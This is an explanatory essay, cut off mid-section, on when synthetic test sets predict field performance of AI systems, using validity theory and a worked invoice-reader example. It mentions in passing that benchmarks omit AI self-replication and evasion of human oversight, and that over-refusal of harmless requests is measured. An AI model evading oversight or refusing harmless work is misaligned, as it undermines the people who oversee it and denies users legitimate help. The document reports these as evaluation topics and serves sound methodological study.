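# When synthetic test sets predict real-world AI performance and when they mislead

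## What is a synthetic test set, and what would it mean for one to predict performance?

People usually judge an AI system by running it on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers, and counting how often it gets them right. Traditionally, they collect the cases from the real world. They might scan a few thousand invoices that companies sent, or photograph a few hundred streets, and pay someone to write down the correct answer for each. For a synthetic test set, they generate, render, simulate or stage the cases instead. For example, a language model writes a fictional invoice and a web browser draws it.

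Researchers now use synthetic test sets for robots, document readers, drone cameras, face recognition and customer-service chatbots. A system's score on one matters to a buyer or regulator only so far as it predicts field performance, meaning how well the system does in actual use.

Statisticians use the word "synthetic" more narrowly. Donald Rubin proposed in 1993 that statistical offices publish artificial records in place of confidential ones, and Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, still reserve the word for records generated by a model fitted to real individual records. They call data built from summary figures and expert knowledge "simulated". The glossary entry *synthetic data generation* from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise starts from real "seed data". Data from a physics simulator of a robot's workbench would probably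 not count as synthetic under either definition. GovTech Singapore's *What is Synthetic Data?* is closer to how test builders use the word, since its definition begins with data that nobody collected from real-world events. This wider sense suits testing better because simulators and fitted models raise the same doubt about whether somebody's idea of real-world conditions matches the actual conditions.

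### Which part is artificial

Often the content is synthetic. PureDocBench, the document-reading test presented in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), consists of 1,475 pages of 66 types, including invoices, medical records and contracts. A language model wrote each page as web-page code, human screeners removed broken and repetitive pages, and a browser rendered the rest as images. Content can also be partly synthetic. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add debris to the asphalt in real frames from drone videos of city roads.

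Recording conditions are separate from the page's content. The same page can be easy to read in the original and hard to read in a photocopy of a photocopy. Software can imitate poor conditions by adding yellowed paper, a binding shadow, bad light or compression blur to a clean image, whether the page is genuine or invented.

The environment in which a system acts can also be synthetic. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) simulates a bank's call centre. Callers arrive at random, at rates estimated from old call records, and each has a handling time and a maximum wait, after which they hang up. The records date from 1999, so they can't be used to estimate the share of calls an AI voice agent would resolve without staff. The simulator instead draws that share from a range of 14% to 36%, based on a 2024 customer survey. A score in this environment therefore depends on both measurements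 and assumptions.

The user in a test can be simulated too. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the simulated user is a language model playing a traveller who wants to change a flight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models both play the customer and rate the service afterwards, and that a model may resemble people in one job but not the other.

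Grading can be synthetic even when the test items are collected. For example, a search engine returns a real web page for a real query, and a language model, instead of a person, judges whether the page answers it. The score still needs the same kind of check. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to compare automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automation encourages evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

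Some test cases are generated and then physically re-created, which puts them between synthetic and real. PureDocBench's "Real" images are phone photographs of its generated pages after printing, photographs of photocopies and screens, and screenshots that went through social-media compression. Only the capture is real, since the documents themselves are still invented. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes something similar with a robot's table. An image generator produced scenes with unfamiliar toys and coloured cloths, and the team then laid out the same scenes by hand as closely as it could. Re-creating a case removes doubts about the simulated camera or physics, but it doesn't show whether anyone would meet that case in use.

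### Why people make them

The first reason to use a synthetic test set is to save labor, especially in robotics, where someone has to put objects back by hand after every attempt. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video of a room into a simulation with about half an hour of computing on a single graphics card. The simulated robot does not wear out, and the objects return to exactly the same spot each time.

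This repeatability also makes it possible to test options that were never tried. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service roles. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August. As Siddiqui and Perera observe, a real call centre provides results only for the arrangement it adopted, whereas a simulator can replay the same calls with the bot and with the original staff.

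Synthetic test sets can also provide exact answers. When a page image is generated from code, the code already contains every word and table cell, so nobody has to transcribe them. This advantage holds only when the answer exists before the test item does. When a language model writes a question and its answer together, the answer can be wrong. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) checked 80 of its generated multiple-choice items by hand and found three with the wrong answer marked as correct and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. An error rate that high can obscure a three-point difference between two good systems.

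Some cases are too rare or too dangerous to collect. Zhi and colleagues had only 76 real drone images of road debris. The Gemini Robotics Team wanted to know whether a robot would put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor, and staging such scenes with a real robot puts it and people nearby at risk.

Privacy matters most for faces and medical records. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) write that European and Illinois law restrict the collection of facial images, and that a change in consent rules can stop researchers from sharing a data set. Generated faces avoid many of these problems, although GovTech Singapore cautions that synthetic data by itself gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

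Researchers now also generate test sets to get new questions, because AI models learn from so much of the internet. A model trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones. Newly generated items lower that risk until the set is posted online, after which its makers have to generate another. Finally, some researchers want to vary a property that they can't adjust in real data. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) generates artificial networks, which record who is linked to whom, because the standard real ones are fixed and cover some types of network poorly. With a generator, researchers can raise or lower the tendency of like to link with like and see how a model's performance changes.

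A synthetic test set can be cheap, exact, safe, private and new, but none of these qualities affects whether its score predicts field performance.

### Level, ranking and failure pattern

An accounting firm that wants a program to read its invoices has three separate things to find out. A synthetic test set may be useful for one and useless for another.

One thing a test set might predict is the level of performance, meaning the score itself. If 10,000 invoices arrive each month, the firm needs to know whether the program will misread 500 or 3,000, because clerks have to handle those. Decisions about deployment, staffing and contractual guarantees all depend on the level.

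Another is the ranking of the competing systems. When the firm is deciding which program to license, or which of two versions to keep developing, it can accept scores that are all too high as long as the best program still ranks first. Many builders of simulators aim only for this. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) write that they want one robot policy (the learned program that turns what a robot senses into actions) to beat another in simulation whenever it does so on the real machine. They do not seek a one-to-one copy of real behaviour.

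The failure pattern, meaning which cases go wrong, helps the people who have to repair the system or work around it. If the system fails on handwritten invoices, for example, the firm can send them to a clerk, or the developer can collect more of them. The Gemini Robotics Team got this kind of information by watching its generated videos, in which the policy went for a familiar banana when told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl.

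A synthetic set that reproduced every success and failure on matching cases would also get the level right, and a set that got every system's level exactly right would also get the ranking right. The reverse isn't true in either case. Zhi and colleagues report a case in which the best system stayed best while its score and its errors changed. They call trust in a synthetic set "decision-specific", which seems right. The International Network asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. For synthetic sets, that means knowing which of the three kinds of prediction they need.

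Failure patterns are the hardest to check because average scores don't show them. A program can score 80% on two sets but fail on tables in one and on handwriting in the other. The best evidence comes from a paired comparison, which runs the same systems on matched synthetic and real cases so that their failures can be compared case by case. Without matched cases, one can still compare error types or categories. In grading, too, a model can agree with people more on rankings than on individual cases. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a comparison of language models that grade search results, includes graders that agree only weakly with people about single results but rank the search systems in a moderately similar order.

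### Measuring agreement: an example with four systems

Level and ranking have standard measures, and computing them all on the same numbers is the easiest way to see what each one misses. Suppose the firm tries four programs on a synthetic set and later measures their accuracy on its own post. The figures are invented.

| Program | Synthetic score | Field score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
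| Ash | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Birch | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Cedar | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Elm | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Write sᵢ for the synthetic score of program i, fᵢ for its field score, and n for the number of programs. The mean bias is the average overstatement:

mean bias = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − fᵢ)

The mean bias here is 0.93/4, or about 0.23. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated tests for surgical robots, reports mean bias alongside Pearson's r and the MMRV, both explained below. Overstatements and understatements cancel out, so a mean bias of zero can hide large errors. Borsukiewicz and colleagues use the mean absolute error, which drops the signs of the errors before averaging. In this example the two measures are equal because every score is too high.

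If the synthetic set overstated every system's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But it overstates Ash's score by 0.12 more than Birch's, so Ash leads by 0.02 on the synthetic set and trails by 0.10 in the field. Two systems switch order when the extra overstatement of the leader's score exceeds its synthetic lead, so the ranking is least reliable when synthetic scores are close.

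Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With s̄ and f̄ for the two averages,

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(fᵢ − f̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² ]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and here it is about 0.96, which most readers would consider a very good result for the synthetic set. Halving every synthetic score, or subtracting 0.3 from each, leaves r unchanged, so r carries no information about the level of the scores. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026), both on robot simulators, therefore overstate what r measures when they describe it as capturing agreement or calibration at the level of scores. It doesn't directly measure the ranking either.

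For the ranking there are two classical measures. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Where there are no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between a program's two ranks, it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Ash and Birch have each moved by one place, so the sum is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau counts pairs of programs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / [n(n − 1)/2]

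Four programs make six pairs. Five are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is easy to interpret. As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − tau)/2, here one in six. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language-model evaluation, reports the share of pairs in the right order, also because it is easy to interpret.

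Both rank measures treat every swap alike. Exchanging two programs with field scores of 0.70 and 0.69 costs as much as exchanging neighbours at 0.70 and 0.30, though the former mistake is harmless and may be mere noise in the field trial. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to deal with this. For each system, find all the others that the synthetic set puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest field gap among them, or zero if there are none. Then average over the systems:

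MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ = |fᵢ − fⱼ| if the synthetic set orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise

A lower MMRV is better. Ash and Birch each have a worst violation of 0.10 while Cedar and Elm have none, so the MMRV is 0.20/4 = 0.05. One weakness of this measure is that it can never exceed the spread of the field scores. If all the programs lie within 0.05 of each other in the field, the MMRV will be 0.05 or less even when the synthetic order is random.

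A firm that buys one program may care most about how much field performance it loses by choosing the program with the best synthetic score. *Synthics* (2026), which uses artificial data to choose settings for machine-learning models, calls this loss regret. In that study, many of the 20 candidate settings performed almost equally well on real data, so even a middling choice lost little performance. In the invoice example, the firm chooses Ash and gets 0.60 when it could have had 0.70, so its regret is 0.10 despite the correlation of 0.96.

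Most of that 0.96 comes from Elm, which is far below the others on both sets and contributes about 70% of the numerator in Pearson's formula. The table shows the effect of removing Elm.

| Measure | All four programs | Without Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Pearson's r | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| MMRV | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Regret | 0.10 | 0.10 |

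Nothing about the synthetic set has changed, and the firm was never going to buy Elm. Making Elm worse still, with 0.10 on the synthetic set and 0.05 in the field, would push r up to 0.99 while the wrong program stayed on top. One very weak system in the comparison inflates the correlation, because almost any test can tell it from the rest. The rank measures profit too, since each pair that includes Elm is an easy one to get right. Only the regret stands still. (With so few systems every one of these correlations is also very uncertain.)

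This problem has occurred with real data in machine translation. Researchers had long judged automatic scoring methods by how well the scores correlated with human ratings across competing translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recomputed the correlations from a 2019 competition after removing outlier systems. For English to Kazakh, removing two of the eleven systems lowered the correlation for BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with a human translation, from 0.85 to 0.58. For English to German, another method's correlation fell from 0.92 to about zero, because the original figure had depended entirely on the method giving very bad output low scores.

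Outliers do not always raise a correlation. For translation from Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when the outlier, a poor system that most of the automatic methods had overrated, was removed. Discarding it would have hidden a real fault in the methods, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the trimmed figure. They also chose outliers by human rating alone, because a system whose automatic score is far out of line with its human rating may reveal the kind of error one is looking for. In robotics, Li and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which all the policies perform about equally well and small chance differences in the real trials can change r substantially.

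A correlation between synthetic and field scores therefore means little unless we know which systems it was computed on. A firm choosing among three decent programs needs the correlation among decent programs. An r of 0.96 that depends on including Elm is evidence that the test set separates working invoice readers from very bad ones, but a dozen invoices would have been enough for that.

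## Does the set measure the ability that matters in use?

Ash, the program with the best score on the accounting firm's synthetic invoices, came second on the firm's real post. Correlations and rank measures show this mismatch but not its cause. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because an anxiety questionnaire is also an artificial task whose score stands in for something else. They call the ability or trait that a score is meant to measure the "construct", and the degree to which the score reflects it "construct validity".

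Some tests can do without a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but finds that the score on a block test predicts something he does care about. He needs only the correlation and a record of how it was measured. The firm can't rely on such a correlation alone. To compute it, the firm would have to know how its candidate programs do on real post, and then it would hardly need the synthetic set. It wants to use the score for programs and suppliers that nobody has tried yet, and Cronbach and Meehl argue that predictions about new situations depend on some general idea of what the test measures.

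### A network of expected relations

Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so Cronbach and Meehl propose checking a test of it against everything that a theory of anxiety leads us to expect. They call these expected relations a nomological network. In their invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favour anxiety, because the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which ambition should affect.

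An invoice set can have a network of predictions too. If the score reflects the ability to read invoices, programs that do well on the set should also do well on real receipts and purchase orders, and moving the total to another corner of the page should make little difference. Cronbach and Meehl also describe a check based on coaching, in which a test is a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, and a poor one if only the scores rise. The firm could ask a supplier to train its program on a few hundred pages from the generator and see whether accuracy on real invoices rises with the synthetic score.

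When a prediction fails, the test or the theory could be wrong, which leaves room for excuses. Cronbach and Meehl argue that people who keep getting negative results can't go on claiming that their test measures the construct.

### What the generator leaves out and what it adds

Suppose a language model wrote the text of the firm's 1,000 synthetic invoices and a browser laid them out in 20 templates. Messick describes two threats to construct validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) and says every test is exposed to both.

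One problem is construct under-representation, in which the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. The real post includes invoices with a handwritten correction, a "received" stamp across the total, or a column that the supplier added up wrongly. The synthetic set may contain none of these, even if nobody chose to exclude them, because a language model asked for an invoice tends to write a complete and correct one.

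The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something besides the ability affects the score. It can make a test too easy. If all 20 templates put the total at the bottom right, and it is always the largest number on the page, a program can find it without reading the word "total". It can also make a test too hard. The language model might write three-line item descriptions in a style no hardware wholesaler would use, and a program would lose marks on text it will never have to process in real use.

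What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the scores are used to support. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading. Weak readers score too low if the test is supposed to measure only knowledge, but the reading belongs in the test if the aim is to predict success in a job that requires both knowledge and reading. Similarly, if most of the firm's suppliers use the same accounting software, the software's fixed layout is part of the job.

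Either threat could explain what happened to Ash. If 40% of real invoices have handwriting or stamps on them, and Ash reads 90% of the clean invoices correctly but only 15% of the marked ones, its field score is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. If Birch reads 88% of the clean invoices and 43% of the marked ones, it scores 0.70. These are the field scores from the earlier example, and here the whole reversal comes from the handwriting and stamps missing from the synthetic set. But Ash would also score 0.60 if it relied on the position of the total and misread 40% of real invoices, clean and marked alike.

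If handwriting is causing the errors, the firm should add marked pages to the test set, and if Ash is relying on position, the firm should vary where the totals appear. The firm can't tell which from the scores, so someone has to check the real invoices that Ash misread to see whether the errors cluster on the marked ones.

The two threats also affect the three kinds of prediction differently. An irrelevant clue changes the ranking only if it helps some programs more than others. Leaving out a kind of invoice always harms the prediction of the failure pattern, since a set without handwritten invoices can't reveal handwriting errors.

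### From a mark to a purchase

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats the use of a score as an argument with several steps, each of which may fail. The primer *Validation of educational assessments*, which covers tests that use simulation, lists the steps. An examiner turns a performance into a score (scoring), takes the score to reflect performance in the test setting generally (generalization), takes that to reflect performance in real life (extrapolation), and bases a decision on it (decision).

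For the invoices, scoring means marking what a program returned as right or wrong. This works well with generated pages because the code contains the answers, but mistakes still happen. The browser may cut off a column that the answer key includes, or the marking script may reject "1200" because the key gives "1,200.00".

Generalization is the step from results on these 1,000 invoices to results on all the invoices the generator could make. With 20 templates, each layout occurs about 50 times. If a program tends to either handle a layout or fail on it, the set contains only 20 independent trials of that skill. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, therefore recommends holding back whole templates, not just single items, to test this step. Results from few templates may also look reassuringly consistent, but Cronbach and Meehl warn against listing consistency within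 a test as evidence of validity. They note that a very consistent test may be less valid, presumably because its items all cover the same narrow range of material.

Extrapolation is the step from the generator's invoices to the ones that arrive in the post. The firm's argument fails at this step because the generated invoices have no handwriting and always put the totals in the same place. Generating another 100,000 pages would make the firm's estimate of the average on generated invoices very precise, but it would bring that estimate no closer to the average on real ones. This step is a matter of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another.

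The firm needs more than a correct estimate of field accuracy to decide which program to buy. A plain accuracy score treats all misread fields alike, but a wrong total costs the firm more than a wrong postcode. A slower program may also hold up payments, and the most accurate one may be too expensive.

Kane says that strong evidence for one part of an argument can't make up for weakness in another. This matters especially for synthetic sets because their advantages, exact answers and an unlimited supply of items, help with scoring and generalization. A report on such a set can therefore include many careful checks but no evidence about extrapolation.

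### Kinds of evidence, and why a realistic look is not one of them

Content evidence concerns whether the test items fairly sample the tasks that matter. Cronbach and Meehl describe the procedure as defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. The firm could sort last year's post by type, supplier and condition, and compare the shares with those in the synthetic set. Messick adds that the items must represent all the important parts of the domain as well as being relevant. A thousand clean invoices would all be relevant but would leave out other types and conditions of post.

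Criterion evidence comes from comparing the test score with an independent measure of what the test is meant to predict. The firm might run the four programs on a batch of real invoices that clerks have transcribed. The criterion can also be faulty, since clerks make typing errors and a program may lose marks for a correct answer. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a test may turn out to be better than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, but thermometers proved so much more consistent that people no longer check them against touch.

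Convergent evidence shows that a test agrees with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not agree with measures of different abilities. Both matter because a test may correlate with nearly everything. If the programs' synthetic invoice scores follow their scores on a general-knowledge quiz as closely as their scores on real receipts, the set may be measuring the size of the language model inside each program. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this kind of problem in results from a public leaderboard. When researchers analyze AI test scores with the statistical methods psychologists use to study human abilities, the "abilities" they extract are often proxies for model size.

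Correlations like these can put rough limits on how much of a score is relevant. Cronbach and Meehl define creativity as independent of knowledge and consider a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that call for some creativity, then at least about 36% is relevant, though this estimate is tentative because the puzzles are an imperfect measure too. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but most synthetic test sets come without even a rough estimate like this.

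Psychologists say that a test has face validity when it looks as if it measures the right thing. Cronbach and Meehl note that a column of mercury has no face validity as a measure of heat. A test can be good without resembling what it measures, and resemblance alone doesn't make it good. If the firm's clerks can't tell the generated invoices from real ones, that shows only that the pages look real to clerks. A program may pick up regularities that people overlook, such as identical column spacing on every page. Messick considers irrelevant clues a particular concern in "authentic" simulations of real tasks, because people use hints in the context to cope with all the detail. It would be more useful to ask the clerks which kinds of invoice are missing.

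### How AI benchmarks fare

Makers of AI tests have mostly not collected such evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of them, or about 70, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). In the rest, a reader can't tell whether one model would still lead another on new questions from the same source. Those articles fail at the generalization step, which is much easier to check than extrapolation.

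Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, collects more direct evidence about tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. An examination of ten popular agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. In one example of irrelevant easiness, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, probably because the correct outcome of those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged. As an example of under-representation, Caban cites a study that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act and found none about self-replication or evading human oversight.

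Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of convergent and discriminant evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable results, they computed Spearman's rho between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The rankings should agree closely when two benchmarks share a label and less closely when they don't.

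Tests of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with other tests under the same label. Reasoning and knowledge tests had the opposite problem, because reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. At the level of single questions, one underlying ability per model predicted its answers on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as well as two separate abilities did.

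Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared format (multiple choice, exact matching, or free answers marked by a language model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14. When they reduced format to two categories, marked by a language model or not, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. So if two synthetic sets rank programs alike and a language model marks both, the agreement may come from the marking.

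They also examined individual benchmarks, including BBQ, which is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. On average, the correlation between BBQ's accuracy score and reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests. By contrast, a test of over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, fitted its own label far better than any of the alternative labels.

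I don't think these results prove that most benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that bias and safety may each cover several things, in which case two sound tests of either could disagree. They also didn't correct for general ability. If large models are better than small ones at both reasoning and knowledge, even perfect tests of the two would rank the models alike, and Kearns's finding about size makes this quite likely. The study gives good reason to doubt the labels on benchmarks, but it didn't measure performance in use, so a buyer can't use it to learn which benchmark would have predicted that performance.

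### Sound studies that do not join up

A buyer often has to combine several studies. The supplier reports a benchmark score, and the firm knows from its own records how many errors its clerks catch, so it seems natural to multiply. Reynolds argues that two inferences can each have good support while the chain made from them has none. With C₁ and C₂ for the inferences and Warr for "is warranted",

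Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing the first inference and then the second.

Two studies can both be accurate and still not measure a failure that matters in use. Reynolds gives an invented example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of made-up citations in memos from a product that searches for its own texts. But the product overlooks a controlling case in 20% of memos, and those memos stay defective because the lawyers' procedure doesn't include looking for missing cases.

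Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of "hallucinations", meaning false or unsupported statements, because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

The chain can also fail when both studies concern the same programs and the same cases. Let B be a program's benchmark score, D whether it misreads an invoice, and Z whether an error remains after a clerk has checked the result. Then

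P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

with the sum running over both values of D. The firm's records give only P(Z | D), the chance that a misreading gets past a clerk, averaged over all programs. That will do only if clerks are equally good at catching every program's errors.

Suppose one program fills in every field and gets 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong, while another leaves unclear fields blank and gets 150 wrong. Blanks are easy to spot, so clerks catch 144 of the second program's errors but only 80 of the first's. Overall they catch 224 of 250, or about 90%. If the firm applied that 90% to both programs, it would expect 10 errors to remain with the first and 15 with the second. It would then buy the first program, which actually leaves 20 errors, instead of the second, which leaves 6.

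One could object that this adds nothing to Kane, who already requires support for every assumption in an argument. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework can accommodate it. In practice, though, the supplier and the buyer each do their own study, and nobody is responsible for connecting the two. Reynolds therefore suggests recording the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period for each study. Comparing the records would reveal the gap in the legal example, but not the one between the two invoice programs, because all five entries could match.

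Caban takes a simpler approach to chains, multiplying together the validity figures for each stage. A test that keeps 70% of the valid signal in generating tasks, 80% in simulating users and 75% in marking would keep at most 42% overall. Caban calls this a heuristic, and it shows that small faults add up. It shouldn't be used for actual calculation, because the validity of a task and the validity of a mark have no common unit. In Reynolds's legal case, for example, multiplying 90% by 99% gives 89%, which looks reassuring but isn't a measure of anything.

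### Narrow tests for narrow claims

A firm needs less evidence when it makes a narrower claim about what its synthetic test set shows. Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same 1,000 invoices can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for a law office that tests an AI assistant on the office's own files. After review by a lawyer, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses is defective, which meets the office's limit of 3% even allowing for chance. For notice periods, 18 of 200 memos are defective, which clearly exceeds the limit. These results support the narrow claim about termination clauses, but not the claim that the assistant can handle employment law.

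Synthetic sets are better than real post for testing some narrow claims. To find out whether a program overlooks minus signs on credit notes, a firm can generate 200 pairs of pages that are identical except for the sign, which real post doesn't contain. If the program reads the same amount from both pages in a pair, the firm knows it missed the sign, whatever the rest of the post looks like.

Generated pages can also rule programs out. A program that can't read a clean, plainly printed invoice is unlikely to read the same invoice with a stamp on it, though success on clean pages proves little about stamped ones. A failure may also come from an oddity of the generator rather than from poor reading, so the firm should look at a sample of the failures before it rejects a program.

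People tend to broaden narrow claims when they repeat them. "Read 94% of clean invoices in our 20 templates" becomes "94% accurate on invoices", and the change is easy to miss because both versions mention invoices. Desai and colleagues ask benchmark makers to state the scope and boundaries of the concept they intend to measure, which would at least let readers see the change. To decide what to buy, the firm would still need a ranking based on its own post.

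## When does a result on made data carry over to the field?

The accounting firm needs clerks to transcribe its own post before it can rank programs on it, so it has good reason to ask when a result on generated invoices would also hold on real ones. Kane calls the step from one to the other extrapolation. Education researchers and psychologists have argued about it for decades, because they can control almost everything in an experiment but then have to show that the finding applies in an ordinary classroom.

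Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguish internal validity, whether a treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, from external validity, which concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalizes. They think nobody can completely settle external validity. Strictly, an experiment shows an effect only under the conditions its groups shared, including the barometric pressure, so anyone who generalizes is guessing which conditions matter. Experience makes some guesses better than others. Researchers studying teaching can safely ignore the pupils' orientation in the earth's magnetic field, but not whether the pupils took a test beforehand. For iron bars, the magnetic field may matter a great deal, but weighing a bar beforehand doesn't change it. Similarly, the firm can assume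 that invoice numbers don't affect how well a program reads a page, but it can't assume the same about glare.

Lee Cronbach's checklist helps in guessing whether a result will carry over. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) explains that Cronbach described every study by its units, treatments, observations and settings. He wrote "utos" for the instances studied, "UTOS" for the domain the researcher asked about, and "*UTOS" for units, treatments, variables and settings that nobody observed directly. In an invoice test, the units are pages, the treatment is one version of a program, the observations are the marks its output receives, and the setting includes how pages reach the program. Test makers put most of their effort into realistic pages, but any of the four can differ in use. The supplier may have tested a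 slower, more accurate version than the one it sells, or the marking script may have accepted dates that the firm's accounting software rejects.

Generalizing can mean applying a group result to a single case, as well as going from a small group to a larger one. In Cronbach's example, a study compares private and public schools, and parents want to know which would be better for their own child. A firm reading a benchmark average has the same problem, because an average that is right across a thousand firms may still be wrong for that firm.

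### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik accused colleagues of a double standard: they selected the people they studied carefully but chose tasks for convenience, then generalized to other tasks. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his alternative, representative design, in which the researcher draws tasks, preferably at random, from the environment the finding is supposed to cover. Brunswik worried that a laboratory task might otherwise be "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student around for four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations, none of them picked for being interesting.

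Research on overconfidence shows how much a result can depend on the choice of tasks. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting asked people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities is larger, and how confident they were in each answer. On a selected set of questions, people were right 52.9% of the time but their confidence averaged 66.7%. On questions about randomly drawn German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time and their confidence averaged 70.8%, so the overconfidence vanished. The researchers proposed that question writers favour cases in which a normally good clue misleads. For example, Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and Baltimore doesn't, yet Baltimore had more inhabitants. A later review of 130 data sets found the same contrast between selected and representative questions.

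A test maker who asks a language model for "challenging" invoices, or keeps only the pages that existing programs get wrong, is selecting in the same way. Such pages are useful for finding weaknesses, but programs will score lower on them than on ordinary post. Representative sampling doesn't always change the result. Dhami and colleagues also collected nine comparisons of how people weigh information on representative and unrepresentative cases, and the original researchers reported differences in six and none in three.

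Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond allowed researchers to construct cases, provided that the features have the same values, frequencies and correlations as in the real environment. This is the version of representative design closest to a synthetic test set, and researchers have found it hard to follow. Of 42 studies in Brunswik's tradition that used hypothetical cases, 33 combined the features factorially, pairing every value of one feature with every value of the others equally often. None of them then discarded the unrealistic combinations. An invoice generator has a similar problem if it draws country, currency and tax rate independently, because it will produce cases such as a Japanese supplier that bills in pesos and charges Norwegian VAT. A program that uses the country to work out an illegible currency sign would lose marks on these invoices, although doing so is sensible on real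 ones.

### When only the mix differs

An unrepresentative set can still give the right answer if the firm knows how it is unrepresentative. Suppose programs A and B read the following percentages of synthetic pages correctly. (All the figures for these two programs are invented.)

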